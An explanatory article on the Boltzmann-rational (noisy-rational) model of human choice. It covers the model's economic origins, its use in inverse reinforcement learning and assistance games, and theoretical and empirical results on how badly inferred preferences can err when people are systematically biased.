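# Can the Boltzmann-rational model of human choice support reliable inference of human preferences?

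## What is the Boltzmann-rational model, and why do AI researchers use it?

The Boltzmann-rational model is a mathematical model of how people choose. It assumes that they pick better options more often than worse ones but make random errors, which become rarer as the gap in value widens. AI researchers use it to infer what people want from what they do, such as which route a driver takes or which of two robot movements someone says looks better. The model, which some authors call noisy rationality, is named after the physicist Ludwig Boltzmann, whose formula for how particles spread across energy levels has the same mathematical form.

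Reinforcement learning is the branch of AI in which a system learns by trial and error to collect reward. It starts from a reward function, which is a numerical score over outcomes or actions, and searches for a good policy, which is a rule giving the action, or the probability of each action, in every situation. Reward inference starts from a person's observed choices and tries to recover the reward function behind them, which here stands for what the person wants. When the observations are demonstrations of a task, researchers call this inverse reinforcement learning. Reward inference needs an assumption about how people turn rewards into choices, because without one a choice carries no information about what the person wants. The Boltzmann-rational model is a very common assumption.

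### The formula

Write v(a) for the value of option a. The model gives the probability of choosing it as

P(a) = exp(β · v(a)) / Σ exp(β · v(b)),

where the sum runs over every option b on offer. The rationality parameter β sets how reliably the better option wins. At β = 0 all options are equally likely, and as β grows the probability of the best one approaches 1. In a task with many steps, v(a) usually means long-run value: the total reward to expect from taking action a now and acting optimally afterwards. Cundy and Filan (2018), in *Exploring Hierarchy-Aware Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, describe this version and also a variant in which the calculation allows for the person's own future errors.

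If two options have values 1 and 0 and β = 1, then exp(1) is about 2.72 and exp(0) is 1, so the better option has probability 2.72/3.72, or 73%. This probability rises to 88% with β = 2 and to over 99% with β = 5. An analyst can also work backwards from choices to values. If someone picks the first option 73% of the time, the odds are 73 to 27, or about 2.7 to 1. The natural logarithm of 2.7 is roughly 1, so the two values differ by about 1 if β = 1. The same 73% also fits a difference of 0.5 with β = 2, because β and the values enter the formula only as a product. The analyst therefore has to fix one of them to infer the other. Adding 10 to both values doesn't change the probabilities, because they depend only on the difference between the values.

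With two options the formula simplifies to

P(a over b) = 1 / (1 + exp(−β · (v(a) − v(b)))).

This is the Bradley-Terry model, which the statisticians Ralph Bradley and Milton Terry published in 1952 for ranking items from paired comparisons. Developers now use it to train reward models for language models.

Researchers usually have only a few choices to observe, in which case they infer preferences using Bayes' rule. Suppose a person either values tea at 1 and coffee at 0 or the reverse, and both hypotheses are equally likely at first. Over ten mornings, the person chooses tea seven times and coffee three times. Each choice of tea multiplies the odds that the person prefers tea by 2.72, and each choice of coffee divides them by 2.72, so the final odds are exp(4), or about 55 to 1. A model that assumes people always choose what they value most would rule out both hypotheses, because the person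 chose each drink at least once.

### Origins in economics, and the duplicate bus

The formula is older than its use in AI. As Germán Rodríguez explains in his course notes on statistics, the psychologist R. Duncan Luce derived it in 1959 from the single requirement that the odds of choosing one option over another should not depend on which other options are available. Economists call this requirement the independence of irrelevant alternatives. The economist Daniel McFadden reached the same formula in a different way. He set out the approach in *Conditional Logit Analysis of Qualitative Choice Behavior* (1972), a working paper published in 1974, and in *Quantal Choice Analysis* (1976) he traced it to Luce's theory and to a practical problem about how highway planners select routes.

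McFadden's version is a random utility model. Each option has a utility U(a) = v(a) + ε(a), where v(a) is the part the analyst can account for and ε(a) is a random remainder, and the person takes the option with the highest U. With two options, a and b, the person picks a whenever ε(b) − ε(a) is smaller than v(a) − v(b). If the remainders are independent draws from the same Gumbel distribution, a lopsided bell curve with a long right tail, their difference follows a logistic distribution, which gives exactly the Bradley-Terry formula. The same assumption gives the general formula when there are more options. β is smaller when the remainders are more spread out.

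Economists and AI researchers interpret that noise differently. In a random utility model, the person isn't necessarily making a mistake, because ε can include tastes and circumstances that the analyst didn't record. AI researchers mostly treat the same noise as error, though the choice frequencies are identical under both interpretations.

The economist Gérard Debreu soon objected to Luce's requirement, and textbooks now illustrate his objection with buses. Suppose half of a town's commuters drive and half take a red bus, and the bus company then adds a blue bus that is identical except for its paint. Drivers have no reason to switch, so the car's share should stay near 1/2, with the two buses splitting the rest. But the formula keeps the odds between car and red bus at 1 to 1 and gives the blue bus the same weight, so each option ends up with 1/3. According to lecture notes from the University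 of Chicago (2023), the error comes from assuming that the remainders are independent, when whatever makes a commuter dislike the red bus today also applies to the blue one. McFadden himself called Luce's requirement "sometimes undesirable". It is also useful, according to the same notes, because it lets an analyst who has estimated the value of existing goods predict the share of a new one from its characteristics alone.

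Duplicates are a bigger problem in robotics than in transport surveys, because a robot's possible paths form a continuum in which almost every path has near-copies. In *LESS is More*, Bobu, Scobee and colleagues (2020) proposed a corrected model, LESS, which divides the exponential weight of each path by a measure of how many similar paths surround it. A cluster of near-identical paths then counts for roughly as much as one path. They tested the model on 77 online participants, who picked a route around an obstacle on a grid. One group chose mainly between two equally short routes, one on the left and one on the right, and 47.5% went left. The other group saw two additional routes on the right. The Boltzmann-rational model predicted that the left share would fall to 23%, while LESS predicted no change. The observed share was 41%, which differed significantly from the Boltzmann prediction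 but not from the LESS prediction. This is modest evidence, since the second group had only 37 people and the task was so simple, but it is consistent with the bus story.

The error also affects inference. If a person demonstrates a path that has many near-copies, the Boltzmann-rational model gives the demonstration too little weight, because so many alternatives were about as good. It gives too much weight to a path with few near-copies. Bobu and colleagues had twelve people guide a robot arm carrying a mug of coffee past a laptop. LESS gave steadier inferences than the standard model from single demonstrations, as long as the set of comparison paths was small, but the standard model was steadier when they pooled all twelve demonstrations.

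### Why the model caught on at Berkeley

Much of the AI research that relies on the formula comes from the University of California, Berkeley, especially from people around its Center for Human-Compatible AI (CHAI), founded by the computer scientist Stuart Russell. One obvious reason to use the model is that it allows for human error. Early inverse reinforcement learning looked for reward functions under which the demonstrated behaviour was at least as good as every alternative. Applied strictly, that requirement rules out the true reward function if the demonstrator makes a single mistake.

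Convenience is another major reason researchers use the model. McFadden noted that the function to maximise when fitting it has a single peak, which a computer can find efficiently, whereas the rival model with normally distributed noise took a lot of computation for four or five options and was impractical for more. Computers have improved since 1976, but the exponential formula is still about the simplest available. The only part that is hard to compute is the sum in the denominator, which for a robot runs over every possible path, so researchers approximate it.

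The model can also be justified theoretically. In 2008, Brian Ziebart and colleagues built an inverse reinforcement learning method on the principle of maximum entropy, which means choosing the most spread-out probability distribution that agrees with what is known. If the only known fact is the average reward a person achieves, maximising entropy gives log P(a) = β · v(a) + constant, which is the Boltzmann-rational model. *Reward-rational (implicit) choice* (Jeon, Milli and Dragan, 2020) applies this to a person who "satisfices", Herbert Simon's word for settling for an option that is good enough. If the person falls short of the best available reward by ε on average, each ε corresponds to exactly one β, and a larger shortfall means a smaller β. The formula therefore adds no assumption beyond the average. This doesn't show that real errors have no other pattern, and an analyst who knows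 that people err in a particular direction can add that as a further constraint.

The other justification treats random choice as a sensible response to the cost of thinking. Ortega and Braun (2012), in *Thermodynamics as a theory of decision-making with information processing costs*, start with a person who has default probabilities p₀(a), the choices that he or she would make without any deliberation. Moving away from the default takes effort. The person maximises expected utility minus 1/β times the distance moved, where distance is the relative entropy between the new probabilities and the old. The solution is

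P(a) ∝ p₀(a) · exp(β · v(a)).

A high β means that deliberation takes little effort. If the default p₀ is uniform, it cancels out and leaves the usual formula. Someone with strong habits has a default far from uniform, so a researcher who uses the standard model will mistake those habits for preferences.

### Assistance games and what they assume

The assistance game, the idea most closely associated with CHAI, does not depend on Boltzmann-rational choice. *Cooperative Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Hadfield-Menell, Dragan and colleagues, 2016) defines it as a game between a human and a robot who act in the same world and receive the same reward. The reward depends on a parameter θ that only the human can observe, so the robot does best by learning about θ from the human's actions and helping accordingly. The definition allows the human any policy. Inverse reinforcement learning is the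 special case in which the robot responds optimally to a human who demonstrates the task as if no robot were there. Boltzmann-rational demonstration is a noisy variation on this case.

Their office-supplies example shows why the distinction matters. A paperclip is worth θ and a staple 1 − θ. The human makes two items, and then the robot makes 90 paperclips, 90 staples or 50 of each. Say θ = 0.52. A human who ignores the robot makes two paperclips, worth 1.04. If every θ was equally likely at the start, the robot infers only that θ is above one half, and makes 90 paperclips, worth 46.8. A human who makes one of each gets only 1.00, but if the robot infers that the human values the two items almost equally, it makes 50 of each, worth 50, so the human gives up 0.04 and gains 3.2. The human does best by teaching the robot, and a model that scores each action by its immediate value does not describe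 that behavior. Solving for the best joint play assumes a rational human, though Malik, Palaniappan and colleagues (2018), in *An Efficient, Generalized Bellman Update For Cooperative Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, found a faster solution method that relaxes this assumption.

Inverse reward design has the Boltzmann-rational model built in. *Inverse Reward Design* (Hadfield-Menell, Milli and colleagues, 2017) describes an engineer, Alice, who writes a reward function for a mobile robot that must navigate to a target. She has grass and dirt paths in mind, so she rewards reaching the target quickly and penalises grass. The robot later meets lava, which she never considered, and if it maximises the written reward literally, it may drive straight through.

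The method treats the written reward as evidence about the true one. Alice, on this account, chose from a menu of reward functions she could have written, and she tended to choose one that produced good behaviour in the training environment:

P(written reward | true reward) ∝ exp(β · expected true reward of the resulting behaviour in training).

The robot then applies Bayes' rule. Two candidates for the true reward might differ only in how they score lava. The training environment contains no lava, so every reward function Alice could have written does equally well there under both candidates, and her choice leaves the robot as uncertain about lava as it was before. A candidate that gives grass a high score becomes less likely, because Alice would probably not have written a reward function that avoids grass if that candidate were true. The robot therefore becomes confident about the terrain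 that Alice tested and remains uncertain about everything else. Finally, it plans by sampling plausible reward functions and taking the path whose worst-case score across the sample is highest.

In simulated grid worlds with no lava in training and 5% lava in the test, this robot avoided lava far more reliably than one that followed the written reward literally. It did less well when a classifier had already sorted the terrain into known categories, because lava could then be mistaken for something familiar. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues acknowledge that the robot would also avoid an unfamiliar pot of gold. No human designers took part, and the model assumes that designers' errors are independent, with no systematic bias. *Active Inverse Reward Design* (2018) notes that the robot must also know which rewards the designer could have written and the planning method that turns a reward into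 behaviour.

### One formula for many kinds of feedback

If writing a reward function can count as a noisy choice, so can a lot else. Jeon and colleagues turned this into a general recipe with two ingredients. The choice set C contains everything the person could have done. The grounding function ψ translates each of those options into robot behaviour, because a reward function scores what a robot does and has no score for a shove or a sentence. The probability of a choice c, given reward function r, is then

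P(c | r, C) = exp(β · r(ψ(c))) / Σ exp(β · r(ψ(c′))),

with the sum over all c′ in C. If an option corresponds to a range of possible behaviours, the expected reward takes the place of r.

| Feedback | Choice set | What each choice stands for |
|---|---|---|
| Comparison | The two trajectories on display | The trajectory itself |
| Demonstration | Every trajectory the person could have performed | The trajectory itself |
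| Correction | Every push the person could have given the robot | The robot's planned path, bent smoothly to pass through the new position |
| Switching off | Press the button, or do nothing | Stopping where it is, or carrying on as planned |

Suppose a person corrects a robot by nudging its arm away from a laptop. The nudge moves the arm at one moment, but the grounding function spreads the change along the whole path, and the robot compares this new path with the ones that other nudges would have produced. It then assigns more probability to reward functions that favour distance from the laptop. Since every kind of feedback yields a probability of the same form, a robot can multiply these probabilities (assuming the pieces of feedback are independent given the reward function) and learn from all the feedback at once. In grid-world simulations, demonstrations were more informative at first,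 while comparisons became more useful later for fine-tuning.

The model's main weakness is its reliance on the choice set, the options the person is assumed to choose among. These are shown on the screen in a comparison, but the analyst has to guess them in a demonstration, and Jeon and colleagues warn that a wrong guess can make the inference worse. In an example from Cundy and Filan, someone crossing a city takes a taxi instead of walking and never thinks of borrowing a friend's bicycle. An algorithm that assumes the person rejected the bicycle may conclude that they enjoy sitting in taxis.

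Not all recent assistance systems use the standard formula. In *AssistanceZero*, Laidlaw, Bronstein and colleagues (2025) trained an assistant to help people build houses in the video game Minecraft without seeing the plan. This assistance game has more than 10^400 possible goals. They compared eight models of the human builder, one of which approximated Boltzmann-rational choice. It predicted real players' actions badly and built far too fast, finishing 79% of a house in three minutes, while people finished 25%. Models that only imitated recorded players predicted actions well but built too slowly. The team chose piKL, which combines an imitation model with planning towards the goal. It predicted actions almost as well as pure imitation and completed 26% of a house in three minutes. Real players needed significantly fewer building actions with the resulting assistant than alone.

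piKL is close in form to Ortega and Braun's equation, but its default is learned from recordings of people rather than uniform. Zhu, Katt and Kaski (2026), in *Propose to Learn, Learn to Propose*, also include a default in their model of users who accept or reject an assistant's suggested edits. This default favours rejection more strongly for larger edits, because they are harder to check. A rejection can therefore mean that the suggestion was bad or just that it was too much to read. They have tested the model only in simulation.

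## How wrong are the inferred preferences when people err systematically?

Random errors average out over many choices, but a systematic bias, which pushes choices in a consistent direction, does not. Suppose someone can either take a reward now that they value at 1 or wait for one that they value at 3. Because they overvalue the present, they give the later reward only 0.2 of its proper weight when choosing, so it counts for 0.6. The immediate reward therefore seems better by 0.4, and with β = 5 the person takes it 88% of the time.

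An observer who knows β but assumes no discounting would infer from the 88% rate of immediate choices that the immediate reward is better by 0.4, when it is actually worse by 2. More data would make the observer more confident in this wrong conclusion. If the observer starts with even odds between it and the truth, each immediate choice multiplies the odds in its favour by about 19,000, while each choice to wait divides them by only about 8. Assuming a different β would not correct the error, because every positive β implies that the immediate reward is better.

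Misspecification is a mismatch between how people actually choose and how the inference assumes they choose. Some mismatch is unavoidable. Skalse and Abate (2024) argue in *Partial Identifiability and Misspecification in Inverse Reinforcement Learning* that it may be manageable if a mostly accurate model gives mostly accurate preferences, but perhaps insurmountable if a slight error in the model can cause a large error in the inferred preferences.

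### Adding the bias to the model

One remedy is to describe the bias mathematically and infer it along with the preferences. Evans, Stuhlmüller and Goodman (2015), in *Learning the Preferences of Ignorant, Inconsistent Agents*, kept the exponential choice rule but changed the values that go into it. Their simulated person may have false beliefs, such as thinking a closed restaurant is open. The person also discounts hyperbolically, so a reward with utility U at a delay of d counts for U / (1 + k·d), where k sets the strength of the bias. With k = 1 and delays in days, $110 tomorrow counts for $55, so the person prefers $100 today. But $110 in 31 days counts for $3.44 and $100 in 30 days for $3.23, so the person plans to wait for the $110, then switches to the $100 on day 30.

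Such a person's behavior depends on whether they foresee the change of mind. Alice, who is naive, takes the shortest route to a vegetarian cafe, which passes a donut shop, and she ends up eating donuts. Beth has similar preferences but is sophisticated. She predicts that she would give in, so she takes a longer route that avoids the shop. In the equations, Alice plans as if her future self will keep today's discounts, while Beth plans with the discounts she will actually apply when she gets there.

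Evans and colleagues then inferred utilities, beliefs, discounting and noise together. Alice's route makes little sense for someone without the bias, because it doesn't end at the cafe and there was a closer donut shop. In their model, either a lot of noise or naivety explains it. If she is naive, she must value the cafe more than the donuts, but not by enough to have resisted them. If Beth's detour leads past a closed noodle shop, she may instead have wanted noodles and not known the shop was closed.

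In another scenario, someone eats donuts twice and reaches the cafe once, by Beth's detour. A model without time inconsistency infers that the person prefers donuts, whereas the model of Evans and colleagues gave a 59% probability that they prefer the cafe. Of 50 human judges, 54% chose the cafe, which only weakly supports the second model because the margin of error of 7 percentage points includes an even split. Other experiments by the team give somewhat better evidence that people allow for time inconsistency when they infer preferences. When 120 participants knew that the person was well informed and had seen them choose the cafe before, they rated temptation as the best explanation of both routes. All these experiments measure agreement with human judges, who could be wrong about what someone else wants, and Evans and colleagues say the field needs a better standard.

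### The cost of assuming Boltzmann choice

With real people, a researcher can't easily check an inferred reward function against the true one, because finding the true one requires assumptions about the same biases. Chan, Critch and Dragan (2021), in *Human irrationality*, therefore simulated people whose reward functions they already knew. They created biases by altering the Bellman update, the standard equation for calculating long-run value:

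V(s) = max over a of Σ P(s′ | s, a) · (r(s, a, s′) + γ · V(s′)).

Here V(s) is the value of being in state s and taking the best action a, averaged over the states s′ that might follow. The discount rate γ is the weight on value one step later. Changing different parts of the equation produces different biases. Replacing the maximum with an average that favours better actions gives Boltzmann-rational choice. Distorting the probabilities P gives optimism or an illusion of control over chance events. Changing how the person perceives rewards can make losses count more than gains. Lowering γ or planning only a few steps ahead makes the person myopic.

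The researchers generated 20 random environments with 10 states each and considered 64 possible reward functions. They applied Bayes' rule to up to 30 steps of behaviour and scored the result by the logarithm of the probability it gave to the true reward function, which heavily penalises confident mistakes. Wrongly assuming Boltzmann-rational choice could give a worse score than ignoring the behaviour and keeping the prior. The wrong model also did a lot of harm in a simulated driving task. In a grid world, for example, a myopic person walks to a nearby reward because a bigger one is too far away for them to consider. A Boltzmann-rational person would do this only if the nearby reward were not much smaller, so the algorithm infers that the two rewards are similar in size.

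More encouragingly, inference with the right type of bias but the wrong parameters did much better in many cases than inference with the Boltzmann-rational model. Even confusing two forms of myopia, steep discounting and a short planning horizon, was better than leaving myopia out. A rough model of the bias also helps in the opening example. If the observer knows that the immediate reward is worth 1 but thinks the person weights the later one by 0.4 instead of 0.2, the inferred value of the later reward is 0.6/0.4, or 1.5. This is half the true value, but it correctly ranks the later reward above the immediate one. Any assumed weight below 0.6 would give the same ranking.

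Chan and colleagues also found that biased behaviour can reveal more than perfectly rational behaviour if the algorithm models the bias correctly. In the driving task, a simulated driver who planned seven steps ahead merged between two cars under all four candidate reward functions, so the algorithm could learn almost nothing about the reward function from watching. A driver who planned only three or five steps ahead merged under some of them, but swerved off the road to overtake when the reward for speed was high enough. Noise can help for a similar reason. If someone always takes the better of two options, their choices show only which one is better, whereas the frequencies of a Boltzmann-rational person's choices also show how much better it is. These gains require a precise model of the bias, which nobody has for real people.

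### How much misspecification can inference tolerate?

Simulations cover only the biases that someone thought to include, so researchers have also looked for general guarantees. Hong, Bhatia and Dragan (2022), in *On the Sensitivity of Reward Inference to Misspecified Human Models*, proved one negative and one positive result. The negative result applies to tasks with continuous actions. For any assumed model and any set of demonstrations, there is a human policy arbitrarily close to the model for which the inferred reward parameters have a squared error more than half the largest possible. The proof works because the standard fitting method depends only on the probabilities of the recorded actions, and one can raise those probabilities in spikes so narrow that the policy as a whole hardly changes. To produce this error, a real person would have to be biased at exactly the actions that were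 recorded, which seems unlikely.

For the positive result, write D for the relative entropy between the true and assumed policies, averaged over the states the person visits. Then

expected squared error in the reward parameters ≤ (2/c) · D.

The constant c comes from an assumption called strong log-concavity. It requires the log-probability of each action, as a function of the reward parameters, to curve downwards by at least c everywhere. Roughly, if someone prefers chocolate to vanilla, making chocolate more rewarding must never make them switch to vanilla. Hong and colleagues found that many natural biases satisfy the assumption, but they constructed a simple navigation task that violates it.

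They also showed that D grows at most in proportion to an error in the discount rate or in the person's beliefs about how the world responds to actions. But the constants can be so large that the bound is of no practical use. For example, with four actions, rewards between −1 and 1, and discount rates of 0.98 and 0.99, their formula gives an upper bound of 400 on D.

Their test with people used Lunar Lander, a game where players steer a spacecraft onto a landing pad. Ten people played, and they tended to misjudge gravity and crash before they had moved far enough sideways. The researchers trained a policy to imitate the pooled recordings and treated it as the true human policy. They then inferred the pad's position using a series of assumed models, ranging from near-optimal play to the imitation policy. The error shrank steadily as the model approached the human policy. This supports the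 optimistic view, but the test involved only one unknown number, and the series of models moved directly toward the policy treated as true. In practice, researchers might fix one bias but leave another that had been cancelling it out, which could make the inference worse.

Skalse and Abate (2023), in *Misspecification in Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, found that, given unlimited data, the Boltzmann-rational model recovers the right optimal policy as long as the person takes every action sometimes and the best action most often. Suppose someone picks the best of three options 50% of the time, the second best 10% and the worst 40%. The inference identifies the best option but ranks the worst above the second best. The impatient person in the opening example does not meet the condition, because their most likely choice is the wrong one.

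The observer can recover the whole ordering of policies, from best to worst, only if the person is exactly Boltzmann-rational, but the observer's value of β can be wrong. These guarantees hold only in the environment where the observer watched the person. If the discount rate or the effects of actions change, optimizing the inferred reward function may produce the wrong policy even if the model of the person was perfect.

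Skalse and Abate (2024), in *Quantifying the Sensitivity of Inverse Reinforcement Learning to Misspecification*, proved that a nearly correct discount rate does not guarantee nearly correct inferred preferences, as they had presumed it would in their earlier paper. A version of their example has two routes to a destination, one direct and one with a stop on the way. Any reward function can be turned into a second one by adding 900 to the reward for reaching the stop and subtracting 1,000 from the reward for moving on from it. For a person with a discount rate of 0.9, a loss of 1,000 one step later weighs 900, so the changes cancel and the person behaves identically under both reward functions. At a discount rate of 0.91, the changes make the stop worth 10 less, which can reverse the choice of route. An observer who assumes 0.91 sees the same behaviour in both cases and draws the same conclusion,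 which can't be right for both. However small the error in the discount rate, replacing 900 and 1,000 with large enough numbers produces the same effect.

The same can happen if the observer is wrong about the effects of actions. On a slippery grid, for example, a step to the right might go straight right, diagonally up or diagonally down with equal probability. A reward of 1 for each outcome then has the same average as a reward of −1 for going straight and 2 for each diagonal. On a grid where nobody slips, going right is rewarded under the first reward function and penalized under the second.

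| Result | How the person differs from the model | Measure of error | Finding |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hong and colleagues, negative | Slightly, at exactly the recorded actions | Squared distance between reward parameters | The error can be very large |
| Hong and colleagues, positive | In any way that satisfies strong log-concavity | The same, averaged over datasets | The error is at most proportional to D |
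| Skalse and Abate's 2023 paper | In any way that leaves the best action likeliest | Whether the optimal policies match | They match in the same environment |
| Skalse and Abate's 2023 paper | Only in β | Whether the orderings of policies match | They match in the same environment |
| Skalse and Abate's 2024 paper | Slightly, in the discount rate or the assumed effects of actions | Distance between orderings of policies, in the worst case | No useful guarantee |

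These results are compatible because they rest on different assumptions and measure different things. Skalse and Abate object to the squared distance that Hong and colleagues use. Multiplying a reward function by 100 can move it far from the original by that measure, even though it still ranks policies in the same order. Two reward functions with tiny values can also be very close while ranking policies in opposite orders. Skalse and Abate's own measure runs from 0 for identical rankings to 1 for opposite ones. An error in the discount rate rules out any guarantee of a distance below 0.5, which is about the distance between two unrelated reward functions.

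Even more important, Hong and colleagues' positive theorem assumes that one reward function fits the data best. In the example with two routes, infinitely many fit equally well, because any pair of numbers that cancel could replace the added 900 and subtracted 1,000. Switching between these pairs doesn't change the probability of the data, so that probability isn't strongly log-concave and the theorem doesn't apply. Hong and colleagues avoided this problem in their experiments by inferring only one number. A flexible reward function, such as a large neural network, allows many more offsetting rewards of this kind.

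Still, the 2024 theorems concern the worst case, in which a single problematic pair of reward functions is enough to rule out a guarantee. Skalse and Abate note that prior knowledge, such as knowing that the true reward function is simple, could exclude such pairs. Nobody has shown how often these pairs cause errors in inferring real people's preferences, so the theorems are a stronger argument against claiming guarantees than against using the method.

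### Why β still matters

The finding that a wrong β preserves the ordering of policies assumes unlimited data. *The Effect of Modeling Human Rationality Level on Learning Rewards* (Ghosal, Zurek and colleagues, 2022) studies learning from only a few pieces of feedback, where β determines how strongly each one affects the algorithm's conclusions. If someone picks an option that is worse than the best by 1, the probability of that choice under the true reward function is at most exp(−β). This limit is 37% for β = 1 but under 1% for β = 5, so an algorithm that overestimates β can all but rule out the true reward function after one mistake. Underestimating β is safer because, if the person makes no mistakes, the true reward function still fits as well as any other, and the algorithm is only less certain than it could be.

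Ghosal and colleagues estimated β by asking for feedback on reward functions they had specified. In simulated grid worlds, 20 such responses were enough to make later inferences almost as good as those made with the true β. When people were very noisy, inference was much better with the fitted value than with the default of β = 1. The fitted value also improved inference from systematically biased feedback, both in simulations and in a user study.

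The opening example suggests one way this could work. Calibration would show that the person usually takes the worse option, so the best-fitting non-negative β would be 0. The algorithm would then learn nothing from the person's choices, which is better than learning the opposite of their preferences.

When a robot combines several kinds of feedback, β determines their relative weight. Someone may be clumsy at steering a robot arm but good at saying which of two movements looks better. Using the same β for both then gives their demonstrations too much influence. The choice of β also affects which kind of feedback the robot should ask for. Ghosal and colleagues found that comparisons were more informative than demonstrations at low β, and less informative at high β.

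### People with habits and people who are still learning

No choice of β allows for consistency. If someone walks to work by route A four days in a row although route B is shorter, the standard model with a known reward function still predicts route B on the fifth day, because it treats each day's error as independent. Laidlaw and Dragan (2022), in *The Boltzmann Policy Distribution*, apply the exponential formula to whole policies instead:

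P(policy) ∝ exp(β · expected total reward of the policy).

In this model, the person draws a policy once and sticks to it, so after four walks along route A, a fifth is very likely. In Overcooked, a video game in which two players cook soup together, the model predicted real players' actions far better than the standard model did. It did about as well as an imitation model that needed much more data, and it adapted to a player in under three minutes.

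Laidlaw and Dragan gave their model the reward function and say only that they hope it will improve reward inference. There is some reason to expect this, because an observer inferring the reward function with their model would count the four walks as closer to one decision than to four, much as LESS stops near-identical paths from counting as many separate options. The observer of the impatient person would then be less overconfident, but would still err in the same direction. The formula still makes policies with higher reward more likely, so a preference for immediate reward would still best explain a policy of always taking it.

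Other errors fade with experience. In *Learning the Preferences of a Learning Agent*, Abdel Sadek, Bedaywi and colleagues (2026) give the example of a film recommender whose user is still finding out which genres they enjoy. They first assume the observer knows only that the user's average shortfall from the best action shrinks towards zero. The observer can then learn which action is best by guessing that it is the most recent one, but in general can't learn anything more about the user's preferences. A user who watches only thrillers might find everything else worthless or might like all genres equally, and the observer couldn't tell which.

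The observer can learn more from a person who makes Boltzmann-rational choices using reward estimates that approach the true rewards over time. Abdel Sadek and colleagues estimate the rewards from the logarithms of the person's average choice frequencies. If the person's total error grows no faster than the square root of the number of choices, quadrupling the number of observations roughly halves the observer's average error. This bound on the observer's error is weak for options the person rarely picks, and it requires every option to be chosen at least once. It also requires the person's mistakes to disappear over time, so it doesn't cover someone whose impatience doesn't lessen with experience.

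## Can behaviour alone show which choices were mistakes?

Modelling a bias correctly improves inference, but someone first has to decide that it is a bias. The impatient person who takes a reward of 1 now over a reward of 3 later may be making a mistake, or they may care less about the future, so that the later reward is worth only 0.6 to them, and their choices would be the same in both cases.

The alignment researcher Paul Christiano isolated this difficulty in *The easy goal inference problem is still hard* (2015) by imagining a machine with unlimited computing power and a lookup table of what a person would do after any sequence of observations. The machine only has to find a reasonable approximation to what that person wants. Christiano considered this problem wide open, even though neither scarce data nor limited computing power could explain a failure.

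A machine that only needs to perform as well as the person can copy the table. But a machine that plays chess on behalf of a weak player may need to play better than she does, and a perfect predictive model of her moves would reproduce her blunders. To improve on her play, the machine needs to know which moves were blunders, and that depends on what she was trying to do. If she was letting her daughter win, the moves that look like blunders were good ones. Christiano therefore calls the error model "the main affair", because it determines which parts of a person's behaviour the machine should keep and which it should discard. Models are usually trained to predict accurately, and this training does not teach them to tell the two apart.

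Christiano argues that simple error models have been good enough so far because researchers have used them in narrow domains. They can work for driving from one place to another but probably not for designing a city or running a company. He therefore doubts that ambitious value learning will work without new ideas. Arbital's *Ambitious vs. narrow value learning* describes the ambitious version as learning someone's preferences over very long-term outcomes, well enough to continue pursuing their goals after they die. A narrow value learner learns more immediate aims, such as scheduling an appointment. Christiano doesn't expect a model of human imperfections to be any easier to write down than a complete model of human behaviour. He also thinks cognitive science is more likely to show that the question was badly defined than to answer it.

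### Every reward function fits some planner

Armstrong and Mindermann (2017), in *Occam's razor is insufficient to infer the preferences of irrational agents*, proved formal versions of this worry. They model a person as a reward function R and a planner p, which is the process, biases included, that turns the reward function into a policy π, so π = p(R). The observer knows π completely and has to recover p and R, but different pairs can produce the same policy, just as different pairs of numbers multiply to 12.

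For any policy and any reward function, some planner turns that reward function into that policy. One such planner ignores the reward function and always produces the observed policy. Behaviour alone therefore can't rule out any reward function.

Take someone who buys chocolate whenever they can. Armstrong and Mindermann construct three "degenerate" pairs that fit any policy, and for the chocolate buyer they look like this:

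| Interpretation | Reward for buying | Reward for not buying | Planner | What a machine serving this reward function would do |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| The buyer competently pursues chocolate | 1 | 0 | Takes the action with the highest immediate reward | Bring chocolate |
| The buyer wants to avoid chocolate and fails every time | −1 | 0 | Takes the action with the lowest immediate reward | Keep chocolate away |
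| The buyer is indifferent and follows a fixed rule | 0 | 0 | Buys chocolate whatever the rewards are | Anything |

Watching the buyer for longer wouldn't show whether buying chocolate was a mistake. If the local shop closed, the buyer might cross town for chocolate, but so would someone who wants to avoid chocolate and always fails. Asking them wouldn't settle it either, because an answer is one more action, and someone who reliably acts against their own interests would also give the wrong answer.

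Reward inference has other, less serious ambiguities, such as the scale of the rewards. Watching a perfectly rational person in enough different environments resolves much of what matters about those. More observation can't resolve this one, because it remains even when the observer knows what the person would do in every situation. A machine also can't avoid the problem by choosing a cautious policy. Armstrong and Mindermann apply an earlier theorem by Tom Everitt and colleagues, which shows that whatever the machine does, there is a reward function under which it falls short of the best policy by at least half the largest possible shortfall.

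### Why simplicity doesn't settle it

When several theories fit the same data, scientists usually prefer the simplest. Doing the same here seems natural, since the theory that a person fails perfectly at everything sounds contrived. Armstrong and Mindermann measure simplicity by Kolmogorov complexity, the length of the shortest computer program that produces a description of an object.

By this measure, all three degenerate pairs are nearly as simple as any pair that fits the policy can be. A program that produces a fitting pair can also produce the policy with one extra instruction, to apply the planner to the reward function, so no fitting pair can be much simpler than the policy. A program for a degenerate pair needs little more than the policy and a short instruction, such as "give a reward of 1 for whatever the policy does".

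The sensible pair of planner and rewards is the one that matches human judgements about the person's goals and biases. Another pair produces the same behaviour by reversing the sign of every reward and reversing how the planner responds to rewards. The two changes cancel, just as (−3) × (−4) equals 3 × 4. This pair is about as simple as the sensible one, but a machine that pursued its rewards would do the opposite of what the person wants.

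Both results depend on the programming language. In a contrived language, a single 0 could stand for the sensible pair, and every other pair could need a very long program. Armstrong and Mindermann prove the results for any language that can express a few basic operations briefly, such as reversing the sign of a reward function. Penalising slow programs as well as long ones makes little difference. Requiring the planner and the reward function to be about equally complex would exclude the three degenerate pairs, but probably not mixtures that use one degenerate pair in some situations and another in the rest.

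They conjecture, but don't prove, that the sensible pair is more complex than the degenerate ones (Conjecture 9), and they support this with qualitative arguments. A sensible pair has to specify how large each bias is in each situation, while the degenerate pairs contain no such detail. In one experiment, for example, the last digits of people's social security numbers influenced how much they would pay for goods, and the effect seemed stronger for chocolate than for wine. People also disagree about what counts as irrational, both across cultures and within them, so a sensible pair contains information about whoever is judging. Finally, nobody has found a simple way to get from behaviour to a sensible pair, despite a very long search.

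A good objection to this part of the argument is that the same reasoning would seem to make simplicity useless in physics, a conclusion few people accept. Physicists explain the history of the universe with laws and initial conditions, and this pair also has degenerate rivals, such as a universe that began empty with laws that list everything that happened next. The arguments for Conjecture 9 also show only that the sensible pair is complex, not that it is more complex than the shortest program for the policy. Human behaviour comes from a complicated brain, so that program must be long too, and it might work by representing the person's actual goals and biases. In that case, the degenerate pairs would contain the sensible pair and be slightly longer than it.

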